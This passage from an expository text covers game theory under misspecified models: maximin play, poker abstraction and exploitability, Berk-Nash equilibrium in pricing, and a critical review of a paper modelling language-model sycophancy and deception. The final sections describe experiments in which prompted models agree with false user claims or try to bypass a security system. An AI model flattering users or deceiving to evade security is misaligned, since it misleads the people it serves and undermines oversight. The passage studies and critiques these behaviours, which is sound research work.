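The proof constructs such a game. In the three-action game, y is a best response to the equilibrium strategy, and it gives a payoff of 4, 8 or 7 depending on the other player's action. Adding 1.75, −2.25 and −1.25 to the payoffs in the three columns makes y's payoff always 5.75. These additions average zero in equilibrium, so the equilibrium payoff is still 5.75. No strategy can guarantee more, because none does better against the equilibrium strategy, so maximin now guarantees the full equilibrium payoff.

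If both players randomise in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions, then for any margin there is an equivalent game in which a pair of maximin actions is better for both players by that margin. The opposite ranking can also occur among equivalent games. Adding −4, 3 and 3 to the columns of the original table gives a game in which the equilibrium pays 5.25, z is the maximin action, and two maximin players get 6 each. Adding a further 0, 1 and −1 leaves the best responses, the equilibrium payoff, the maximin action and its guarantee of 4 unchanged, but two maximin players now get 5 each, less than the equilibrium payoff. Knowing all the best responses is therefore not enough to tell whether maximin players do better.

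Small changes in payoffs do not generally reverse these rankings. When both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, the games in which maximin is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium fill a positive volume of the space of possible payoffs. No such games exist when each player has only two actions.

Games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium can have positive volume and still be rare. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions in which a player ranks the nine outcomes from 1 to 9, considering only strategies without randomisation. Of these games, 56,000 have at least one equilibrium. Mutual maximin was strictly better for both players than every equilibrium in 1.83 per cent of those 56,000, and some equilibrium was strictly better for both players than mutual maximin in 54.25 per cent.

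The paper concludes that neither rule is better overall, but these figures clearly favour equilibrium play. However, the second figure assumes that players coordinate on a good equilibrium when there are several. In another of the paper's games, two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), but both players get nothing if they aim for different ones. If both pick at random, each averages 1.75, less than the 2 that maximin guarantees. Among games with only one equilibrium, where this problem does not arise, mutual maximin coincided with the equilibrium in 72.72 per cent, was strictly better in 3.86 per cent and was strictly worse in 23.42 per cent.

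Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that there is no general payoff reason to expect zero-sum thinking to die out. Their examples refute the claim that it always harms those who practise it. But an equivalent game can favour maximin even if the game actually being played does not. In the original prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a maximin player defects just as an equilibrium player would, and gains nothing from the zero-sum view. Working out how much a player loses by taking that view in a particular game requires the actual payoffs, including the part that best responses do not reveal, and some idea of how the other players will behave.

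## Poker strategies computed in a smaller game

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so a maximin strategy is an equilibrium strategy, but computing one is hard. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet at every stage. The two-player "limit" version, which fixes the size of each bet, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A computer that examined three billion states per second would need ten years to go through them all once. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

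Researchers therefore built a smaller game, solved it, and played its strategy in the full game. They sorted hands into groups, called buckets, and made the strategy treat all hands in a bucket alike. For no-limit poker, they also kept only a few bet sizes. A smaller problem made by merging situations or removing actions is called an abstraction. Here the abstraction is the model, and the full game is the true environment, where opponents can use every detail of their cards and bet any amount.

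### What merging two hands can cost

An extensive-form game is a tree of possible plays. At each node, a player or chance (such as the deal) selects a branch, and each end point has a payoff for each player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as nodes that differ only in the opponent's cards. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set. Merging two hands merges their information sets, so the strategy must use the same probabilities for both.

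Suppose two players each put one chip in the pot. Player 1 gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and player 2 always has a king. Player 1 can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. In equilibrium, player 1 bets with every ace and bluffs with a third of the queens, and player 2 calls two thirds of the bets. Player 1 then wins a third of a chip per hand on average.

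If the ace and the queen share a bucket, player 1 has to bet equally often with both. An opponent who always calls then wins as much as they lose, so player 1's average winnings fall to zero. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it wins on average than equilibrium play when the opponent best responds, which here is a third of a chip per hand.

Merging the ace of spades with the ace of hearts would have done no harm, because suits don't matter in this game. In *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*, Gilpin and Sandholm automated the search for such mergers. They proved that any equilibrium of the smaller game converts easily into an equilibrium of the original, provided that everyone can see the players' actions and the private information has a suitable ranking. Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) report in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form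 Games* that lossless abstraction made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion nodes. Texas hold'em is still too large after every harmless merger, so researchers also had to merge hands that aren't equivalent.

### Finer models and weaker strategies

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tests whether a strategy improves as its buckets get finer. The test uses Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither matches, the higher card wins.

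They solved many abstractions of this game, varying separately what the player and the modelled opponent could tell apart. The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A small bet is two chips and the ante is one, so a player who gave up the ante every hand would lose 500. "Everything" means the player sees all the cards they would see in the real game. In the other cases, the player learns only whether the shared card matches their own.

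| What the player knows of their own card | What the modelled opponent knows | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| King or not | King or not | 272 |
| Jack, queen or king | Jack, queen or king | 360 |
| Everything | Jack, queen or king | 491 |
| Nothing | Everything | 219 |
| King or not | Everything | 69 |
| Jack, queen or king | Everything | 55 |
| Everything | Everything | 0 |

Letting both players distinguish jacks from queens made the resulting strategy about a third more exploitable. Giving complete information to the player but not to the modelled opponent made it more exploitable still. A strategy that didn't use the player's private card until the shared card appeared was less than half as exploitable, because the solver had computed it against a fully informed opponent.

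A small game can have many equilibria, so the solver might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by computing the least exploitable equilibrium of the game in which both players know their card's rank. Its exploitability was 358, still higher than the 272 of the strategy the solver happened to find in the coarser game.

Bet sizes produced the same effect. In a no-limit version with 12 possible bets, a model in which both players could bet only by going all in produced a strategy with an exploitability of 238 thousandths of a chip. Adding a pot-sized bet raised this to 373, while a model with four bet sizes lowered it to 94. But when the modelled opponent had all 12 bets, a player who could bet only by going all in had an exploitability of just 6. In this game, then, most of the exploitability came from leaving out some of the opponent's bet sizes, and little came from limiting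 the player's own.

A program that faces a bet outside its model also has to convert it into one the model contains. If the opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, the program may treat the bet as four chips, and from then on its figure for the pot is wrong.

### Why refinement can backfire

Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a game you can solve by hand. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

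| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. Suppose the column player has only a and b in the model. Playing B with any probability of at least 5/8 then guarantees 7 in the model, so all of these strategies are equilibrium strategies there, including the 8/9 strategy that is best in the full game.

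Adding c to the model shifts the row player towards A, because c is a good reply to B. The row player's only equilibrium strategy is now to play B with probability 6/11. But the model still lacks d, the best reply to A. In the full game, an opponent who plays d holds this strategy to 3.27, whereas every equilibrium strategy of the coarser model guarantees at least 3.75.

Adding actions for the row player can do similar damage. If the model contains only B and c, the row player has to choose B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the model also includes A, the row player switches to A, which earns 8 against c but 0 against d in the full game. This is model exploitation, since the extra 3 is available only because the modelled opponent cannot play d.

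None of this can happen if the modelled opponent has every action and all the information of the real one. Each strategy then has the same guaranteed value in the model as in the full game, and the solver picks the available strategy with the highest guaranteed value. Refining the abstraction of the player's own side adds strategies and removes none, so the highest guaranteed value cannot fall. In the example, it is 5 with only B and 5.33 with both actions. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) adds that the solution is the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent. A game with even one unabstracted player is usually too large to solve, so poker programmers mostly had to work without this assurance.

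### Limits on the loss

The 2ε bound for games covers only errors in the payoffs. Merging information sets can also distort probabilities, so a bound for abstractions needs more terms. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) uses three kinds of error to compare merged information sets. The payoff error is the difference in payoffs between matching outcomes. The chance error comes from differences in the probabilities of later events, such as the next card. The distribution error comes from differences in the probabilities of the situations within each information set, such as the opponent's possible hands. The chance and distribution errors are scaled by the size of the payoffs.

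If the players use an equilibrium of the small game in the full game, the most that one of them can gain by deviating is at most

Σ P(I) × (2 × (payoff error + chance error) + distribution error)

The sum covers the information sets I that the player can reach with a given plan, and the bound uses the plan that gives the largest sum. P(I) is the probability that chance and the other players allow the player to reach I. Because the terms are weighted by P(I), the bound grows with the number of decisions a player makes in one play of the game, whereas an earlier bound grew with the number of information sets in the whole tree.

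The payoff error is also an average over chance events instead of a maximum, which gives a more sensible measure of similarity between hands. Replacing a pair of aces with a pair of kings or a pair of twos changes the winner against at least one opposing hand, so the two replacements are equally bad when judged by the largest possible error. Kings are much closer to aces than twos are when each error is weighted by its probability.

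In experiments on a small poker game with dice, the bound ranged from roughly equal to the measured regret (the gain available from deviating) to about 100 times as large. At the upper end of that range, it would be little help in judging whether a strategy is good enough to play.

The bound also requires merged situations to have matching sequences of moves by the other players. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that the best abstractions in practice violate this condition, and they give an example of what can then go wrong. Chance puts a player in one of two situations that offer the same moves, left and right, with payoffs that match to within ε. The opponent can tell the situations apart and plays so that left yields v in one and right yields v in the other, while the wrong move yields nothing. A player who distinguishes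 the situations gets v, but one who merges them gets v/2 on average, however small ε is.

The same paper derives an exact formula for the loss that holds without the condition. The formula depends on the strategies themselves, including the best response in the full game, so it can explain a loss afterward but cannot guarantee in advance that the loss will be small.

### What the competition programs could lose

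For years, nobody knew how exploitable the leading Texas hold'em programs were, because computing a best response meant traversing the whole game. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) reorganised the calculation around what both players can see, which let them reuse most of the work. The calculation then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

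Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had measured exploitabilities ranging from 135 to 422 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. In the same units, a player who always folds loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

Match results had shown little of this. None of the other six programs beat the one exploitable for 300, although two were less than half as exploitable. A program exploitable for 399 won the event scored by total winnings against all opponents. Low exploitability protects against a perfectly informed opponent, and no such opponent took part.

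Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions consistently reduced exploitability for all four bucketing methods they tried, so the reversals seen in Leduc hold'em do not seem to be common in the limit game. But as the solver kept improving a strategy in the small game, the strategy's exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, because the later improvements were tailored to the model's errors.

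Computing a strategy with deliberately wrong payoffs sometimes made it less exploitable in the real game. In one abstraction, a strategy computed as if the winner received a 4 per cent bonus was exploitable for 261, compared with 267 for the strategy computed with the true payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggested that the change may mask some of the abstraction's errors, but they had no firm explanation.

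These figures are out of date, because researchers had essentially solved the two-player limit game itself by 2015. In no-limit poker, the main advance was to solve parts of the game during play. A program first computes a coarse strategy for the whole game. When a hand reaches a later stage, the program solves the rest of it again in finer detail, using the coarse strategy to work out which cards each player is likely to hold. It can include the opponent's actual bet in the new calculation instead of rounding it to a size the coarse strategy covers. Libratus, which combined abstraction with this kind of solving, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack re-solved its position throughout the hand, and Čermák and colleagues say it produces less exploitable strategies than programs that compute everything beforehand. They also caution that its method relies on all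 actions being public, as they are in poker.

Their own algorithms start with a crude abstraction and repair it while solving it. They detect where missing information is limiting the solution and restore that information. The strategy provably converges to an equilibrium of the full game, and in some tests the final abstraction had as little as 0.9 per cent of the original information sets.

### Buckets designed by a language model

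The usual methods for deciding which hands are alike need a program that evaluates hands, and many games have none. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, September 2026) instead uses a language model that is given only a description of the game and the situation. The model proposes several features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would mean, and scores every hand on each feature. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the hands into buckets by their scores, and a conventional solver computes the strategy.

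Li and Huang tested the method on two no-limit hold'em endgames with one shared card to come. They compared it with buckets based only on a hand's average chance of winning. The language model's version was 28 per cent more exploitable on average with 20 buckets, but 22 per cent less exploitable with 50 and 62 per cent less with 100. The average chance of winning cannot separate a solid hand from a weak one that the last card might greatly improve, but the extra features can once there are enough buckets. The method was still more exploitable than buckets that also accounted for how much each hand's strength could change. With 50 buckets, those had roughly half the exploitability or less.

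The result depends on a strong language model, since two smaller open models did worse than the simple baseline in both endgames. To check that the agent was not just recalling poker theory, Li and Huang invented a betting game about vehicles racing over unknown terrain. In that game, the method beat a simple ranking by expected distance at every number of buckets tested. They also produced plausible buckets for Omaha poker and mahjong but did not measure exploitability, so it is unknown how well strategies based on those buckets would play.

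### A best response to the wrong opponent

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent but may win little from a weak one. A player who has a model of a particular opponent can try to win more by playing the best response to that model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, examined what happens when the model is wrong.

They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play, counted how often it took each action in each bucket, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. Each response beat the program it was designed for, sometimes by a large margin, but usually lost to other opponents. The response to a very weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from A60, but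 lost 701 to another weak program. A60 beat all six responses designed for other programs, although the near-equilibrium strategy beat A60 comfortably.

Even a small error in the model reduced the winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same solver had run. The response designed for one still beat the other, but by about 30 per cent less than the response designed for that other program did.

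Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium strategy for a game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p in each hand and can otherwise play anything. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. For values in between, any strategy that wins more against the modelled opponent is also more exploitable.

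To see why, let ε be the exploitability of the compromise and v the value of the game. In hands where the opponent plays freely, it limits the compromise to v − ε. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε in those hands. If it also won more against the model, it would earn more overall than the compromise, which is impossible because the compromise is already a best response in the modified game.

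The table compares the approaches for four of the modelled programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target. Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each program so that the compromise's exploitability, measured in the small game, was about 100.

| Modelled program | Best response against it | Best response, average | Compromise against it | Compromise, average | Near-equilibrium strategy against it |
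|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, so the compromise did not always do better across the whole field. But the compromise won far more from the weakest targets and avoided the large losses of the best responses. The worst result for any of the seven compromise strategies was a loss of 45, compared with 701 for the best responses.

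A further test used two competition programs that had not been used to build the strategies. One adaptive player learned during each 1,000-hand match which of four compromise strategies to use, and another did the same with four best responses. Against these programs, the player using compromise strategies won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while the player using best responses did poorly.

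## A monopolist with the wrong demand curve, and language models with a wrong model of feedback

The poker researchers recorded an opponent's play before computing a response, so the response did not affect the data. But when a shop estimates demand from its own sales, its prices determine which sales it observes, those sales determine which demand curve fits best, and that curve determines the next price. The same loop arises whenever an agent retrains its model on data from its own behaviour.

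If the shop's model class is misspecified, it contains no correct curve for the loop to settle on, and the best-fitting curve can change whenever the prices do.

### Which wrong model fits best

The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, divide its true probability by its probability in the model and take the logarithm of the ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms when outcomes occur at their true frequencies:

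D(Q, Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/Q_θ(y))

Here Q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability in the model with parameter θ. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

This measure determines what a learner who follows Bayes' rule comes to believe. Suppose a good bus engine wears out with probability 0.5, but the company considers only 0.6 and 0.7 possible. The divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.7. If 50 of 100 engines wear out, a company that initially thought the two values equally likely will consider 0.6 about 800 times as likely as 0.7. With more data, the company will become almost certain of 0.6, even though the true probability is 0.5.

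When outcomes depend on actions, each action appears in the data as often as the policy takes it. The misfit is then a weighted average,

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D(Q(·|x), Q_θ(·|x))

where σ(x) is the share of periods in which the policy takes action x. An action that the policy never takes has a weight of zero, so errors about it do not count.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) used this measure to describe the policies such a learner can settle on. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the policy is optimal under the learner's belief, and the belief gives weight only to the models that best fit the data from that policy, as measured by K. In a game, every player must meet both conditions. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that players maximise each period's payoff and that payoffs vary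 slightly at random.

### Two prices that undermine themselves

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so it earns 68 or 20 and should always charge 2. The monopolist does not know these averages and believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, which the monopolist considers impossible. Nyarko studied a special case of this problem in 1991.

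Sales are normally distributed around their average with variance 1. The divergence is then half the squared error in average sales, so the best fit is the least-squares line within the permitted range. The table shows this line for different price histories.

| Share of periods at price 2 | Best-fitting a and b | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 | Price that looks better |
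|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any permitted pair with a = 2 + 10b | 54 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Half | 39 and 3.5 | 64 | 40 | 2 |
| 35/36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Neither |
| All | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |

If the monopolist has only ever charged 10, every line through its data makes 2 look like the better price, so it cuts the price. If it has only ever charged 2, the only permitted line that fits perfectly is the one with the highest a and the lowest b. That line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, when the true average is 2 units, so the monopolist raises the price. It never settles on either price, because the data from each make the other look better.

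The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the low price of 2 in 35 of every 36 periods. If the share of low prices rises above that, the fitted slope b falls below 3.33 and the high price looks better, and if the share falls, the low price looks better. The monopolist earns 66.7 per period on average, so its transfer loss is 1.3 per period, or 2 per cent.

Comparing total revenue with the forecast would not reveal the error, because the model also predicts exactly 66.7. The two match because revenue is sales multiplied by price, and at the best-fitting slope the errors in sales, each multiplied by its price, average to zero. The error shows up only in the sales at each price, especially at a price of 10, where the model predicts 6.7 units and the true average is 2.

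Suppose instead that the monopolist charged each price half the time, fitted a line once and never refitted it. It would charge 2 forever and lose nothing, although its model would still be wrong. In this example, the high price keeps coming back because the monopolist refits the line to its own sales.

Fitting a model to one's own behaviour can also make an error harmless. Suppose a worker faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate, the rate on the last bit of income, is the same at every income. Income is effort plus a normally distributed shock, the tax is a quarter of income squared, and the disutility of effort is half of effort squared. The best effort is then 0.67.

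A worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to past tax bills gets the average marginal rate right at their usual level of effort, and so chooses the optimal effort, 0.67. A worker who assumes that tax is proportional to income chooses 0.8, because they mistake the average rate of 20 per cent for the marginal rate, which is 40 per cent. Both workers are wrong about the tax schedule as a whole, but the first loses nothing because their data come from the range of incomes where the slope matters for the decision.

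### Demand with a memory

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the idea to environments whose state changes over time. The best fit depends on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action in the long run. In the paper's dynamic pricing problem, a sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes that only the current price affects sales.

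The following numbers satisfy their conditions. The monopolist can charge 2 or 3 and sells at most one unit per period.

| Price | Chance of a sale after a sale | Chance of a sale after no sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Always charging 2 leads to a sale in 75 per cent of periods and earns 1.50 per period. No other policy is better if the discount factor is above about 0.71. But a monopolist that usually charges 2 and occasionally tries 3 will find that the high price sells 55 per cent of the time and earns 1.65. The high price sells this often because the earlier low prices produced recent sales, but the monopolist ignores that effect and concludes that 3 is the better price. If it usually charges 3, it earns 0.75 per period at that price but 0.90 when it occasionally tries 2.

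In equilibrium, the monopolist charges each price half the time, and both prices appear to earn 1.20. The transfer loss is 0.30 per period, a fifth of the attainable revenue.

Ignoring the memory can also make prices too low. Suppose the prices are 3 and 4, the chances of a sale are unchanged, and the monopolist cares only about current revenue. It should charge 4 after a sale and 3 otherwise. But averaged over both situations, a price of 3 earns 2.25 and a price of 4 earns 2.20, so a monopolist that does not distinguish between the situations always charges 3.

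### Errors that experiments can and cannot remove

The bus manager who undervalues worn engines, and so never keeps one, is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Fudenberg and Levine, among others, developed. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal under a belief that is exactly right about the results of the actions the player takes but may be wrong about the results of other actions. The manager's records never contradict the belief, whereas the two-price monopolist keeps a model that its records do contradict, because no permitted line fits them better.

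Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the model class contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also leave only one possible belief about each action, including those the policy never takes, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Experiments can correct a false belief that the agent has never tested. The manager would learn what worn engines earn by keeping a few in service, provided the manager considers the true figure possible. But experimenting can leave an agent worse off if its model class is misspecified. Charging 2 forever is the best policy in the pricing problem with a memory, and the monopolist could follow it because of a false belief that nobody would buy at 3. Occasional trials at 3 would correct that belief and lead the monopolist to the mixture that earns only 1.20.

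The two-price monopolist cannot learn the true demand line from any experiment, because that line is not among its candidates. Experiments can only change which wrong line fits best, and therefore which price the monopolist chooses.

### Existence and computation

A Berk-Nash equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. Esponda and Pouzo's theorem requires finitely many actions and outcomes, a closed and bounded set of parameters, and probabilities that change continuously with the parameter. It also requires that any model that gives a possible outcome zero probability has models arbitrarily close to it that give every possible outcome positive probability. Without this last condition, an equilibrium may not exist. In equilibrium, the agent may have to randomise, as the two-price monopolist does.

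A learner may also never reach an equilibrium. Suppose a coin is fair, but its owner believes that the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Both models fit equally well, and the owner's belief never settles. In changing environments, a patient learner can settle on behaviour that is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This can happen because the definition holds the agent's beliefs fixed, while the learner expects new information to change them.

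*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) shows how to check the two equilibrium conditions computationally when there are finitely many states and actions. For each model on a finite list, a linear program finds the optimal policies. A model and one of its optimal policies form an equilibrium if no other model on the list fits the true environment better, with each state and action weighted by how often the policy visits it there. The check requires the true transition probabilities, so it is meant for an outside analyst rather than the agent.

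They also propose searching over all pairs of a model and a policy that is optimal under it, and choosing the pair with the smallest misfit. The two-price monopolist is a counterexample to their claim that the result is always an equilibrium. The search selects the line with a = 40 and b = 3.33, together with a price of 2 in every period. Both prices are optimal under that line, and its error at price 2 is small. But the line with b = 3 fits data from price 2 alone perfectly, so the monopolist would adopt that line and raise the price. In an equilibrium, the model must be the best fit to the data when the policy is held fixed, and the search does not ensure this.

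Zhu and Han's learning algorithm tries out candidate models and gradually favours those that fit better. In a test with four candidates, it chose the best one about 82 per cent of the time by the end of 1,500 rounds. The candidates were copies of the true model with different amounts of noise mixed in, so the same one fits best whatever the agent does. The test therefore didn't include what makes these equilibria hard to find, which is that a model's fit can depend on the agent's behaviour.

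### Language models that learn from approval

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), confident fabrication and deception can be optimal under a wrong model of feedback, so they can persist however much feedback the language model gets.

They use a broader concept from later work by Esponda and Pouzo, called Berk-Nash rationalizability, which also covers behaviour that never settles. The procedure for finding the rationalizable actions starts with all actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions. It repeats this step until no more actions can be removed. The final set includes every action that a Bayesian learner keeps returning to in the long run. Both of the two-price monopolist's prices are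 rationalizable, although neither is an equilibrium on its own.

In the model of sycophancy, a user says something false and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. Approval is worth 1 and disapproval 0. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent does not estimate the two probabilities separately. It believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it treats every sign that agreement is popular as a sign that correction is not. If the agent agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

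θ = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree when θ is above 0.5. The table compares its predicted behaviour with that of an agent that knows both probabilities.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Agent with the wrong model | Agent that knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Corrects | Corrects |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Either habit can last | Does whichever is more popular |
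| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Switches back and forth | Does whichever is more popular |

Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees concludes that users would approve of only 40 per cent of corrections, so it keeps agreeing, with a transfer loss of 0.3 per answer. Experimenting can fix this behaviour even though the model stays wrong. If the agent corrects users more than 20 per cent of the time, θ falls below 0.5 and it comes to prefer correcting them.

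When both probabilities are below 0.5, taking either action leads the agent to prefer the other, as with the monopolist's two prices. There is a mixed equilibrium here too, but Xu and colleagues say that this region has none because they count only single actions as equilibria. If the approval rates are 0.4 for agreement and 0.2 for correction, for example, the agent in the mixed equilibrium agrees three quarters of the time.

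The same equations describe fabrication if a fluent falsehood replaces agreement and a truthful answer replaces correction. The boundary at 0.5 comes entirely from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. If the agent believed they added up to 1.2, the boundary would be at 0.6. The paper does not measure whether language models hold any such belief.

### The sycophancy experiment

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, which are older or smaller than today's leading models. In each step, a simulated user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. A random draw then decided whether the satisfaction score was 1 or 0. They prompted the language model to maximise this score and to look at the history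 to see what earned it.

The experiment covered a 10-by-10 grid of approval probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The prompt showed the ten most recent results, and behaviour was measured over the last ten steps of each run.

The results broadly followed the table. When users mostly approved of correction and mostly disapproved of agreement, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. In the opposite case, the models agreed almost all the time. When users mostly approved of both actions, runs differed widely, and some models got stuck agreeing. The models switched between the two actions most often when users mostly disapproved of both.

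Xu and colleagues conclude that the results rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents know the true probabilities. But a much simpler rule would produce roughly the same pattern. An agent that repeats an action after approval and switches after disapproval will mostly choose the popular action when only one is popular. It will tend to stick with whichever action it is taking when both are popular, and switch often when neither is. This rule doesn't require a belief that the two probabilities add up to 1. The agents also took only fifty steps and had a memory of ten results, which is too little to show the long-run behavior that the theory describes.

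### Deception and the belief that it will succeed

In the second model, an agent can act honestly for a guaranteed payoff of 10 or try to bypass a security system. The attempt yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. It has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100), or 0.45. The agent's beliefs about this chance must lie within a fixed range.

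If every risk the agent can believe in is below 0.45, it deceives forever. Suppose it cannot believe in a risk above 0.1 and the true risk is 0.9. Repeated failures push its belief up to 0.1, where it expects to earn 80 per attempt. It actually loses 80 on average, and its transfer loss is 90. If every risk it can believe in is above 0.45, the agent is always honest.

If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45 and the true risk is above 0.45, honesty is a fragile equilibrium. An honest agent learns nothing about the risk of being caught, so a belief that favours deception fits its data just as well.

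To test this, Xu and colleagues gave the same six language models one of three prompts. The first described an overconfident hacker who puts the risk of being caught below 10 per cent, and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The second described a pessimistic researcher who puts the risk above 90 per cent. The third instructed the model to estimate the risk from how often it was caught, but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. The true risk ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

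Models with the overconfident prompt attacked at nearly every step, even when they were certain to be caught. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never attacked, even when there was no risk. With the third prompt, they attacked less often as the true risk rose, but often continued when it was above 0.45.

The first two results mainly show that the models followed their instructions. The prompts specified what the models should believe, and the overconfident prompt also discouraged learning from failure. The pessimistic prompt set safety as the model's highest priority. This changed the model's goal as well as its belief, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

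### Do beliefs matter more than rewards?

Xu and colleagues argue that AI safety depends on an agent's built-in beliefs rather than on the size of its rewards. They recommend designing models that cannot hold dangerous beliefs, for instance by adding a component that cannot output a risk estimate below a set level. They did not build or test such a system.

The paper's experiments do not support this ranking. In the sycophancy experiment, changing only the approval probabilities, with the same instructions, took all six models from almost always agreeing to almost never agreeing. In the deception experiment, the beliefs and the true risk varied, but the payoffs were always 100, 10 and −100.

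In their formula, the risk at which honesty becomes better depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for being caught rises from 100 to 1,000, this threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.08. The agent that cannot believe in a risk above 0.1 will then stop deceiving once enough failures have raised its estimate to 0.08. Changing the rewards can also make a pessimistic agent deceive. An agent that cannot believe in a risk below 0.5 is always honest with the original payoffs, but if the reward for successful deception is 1,000, it deceives whenever its estimate of the risk is below 0.9.

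The theory does support the narrower claim that raising the chance of catching deception does not deter an agent whose beliefs cannot reflect the change.

None of the experiments updated a language model's weights. Each model learned about the rewards only from the results in its prompt. Xu and colleagues defend this design by citing research in which learning from a prompt works like implicit Bayesian updating. They argue that the method preserves the theory's learning process without the cost of training. They also say that earlier training has led language models to confuse user satisfaction with agreement.

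The first argument may justify using prompts to study how language models form expectations from a history, but it does not show that training on human feedback works the same way. That training raises the probability of responses that score well, and it can do so without the model forming any belief about what users approve of. The second argument assumes the confusion that the experiment needed to demonstrate.

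A training experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a language model agrees with users in 90 per cent of its training samples and corrects them in the rest, and users approve of 60 per cent of the agreements and 90 per cent of the corrections. If the language model has the wrong model of feedback that Xu and colleagues describe, θ is 0.55 and it should keep agreeing. If training tracks the two approval rates separately, it should learn to correct users.

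## Robots trained in simulators

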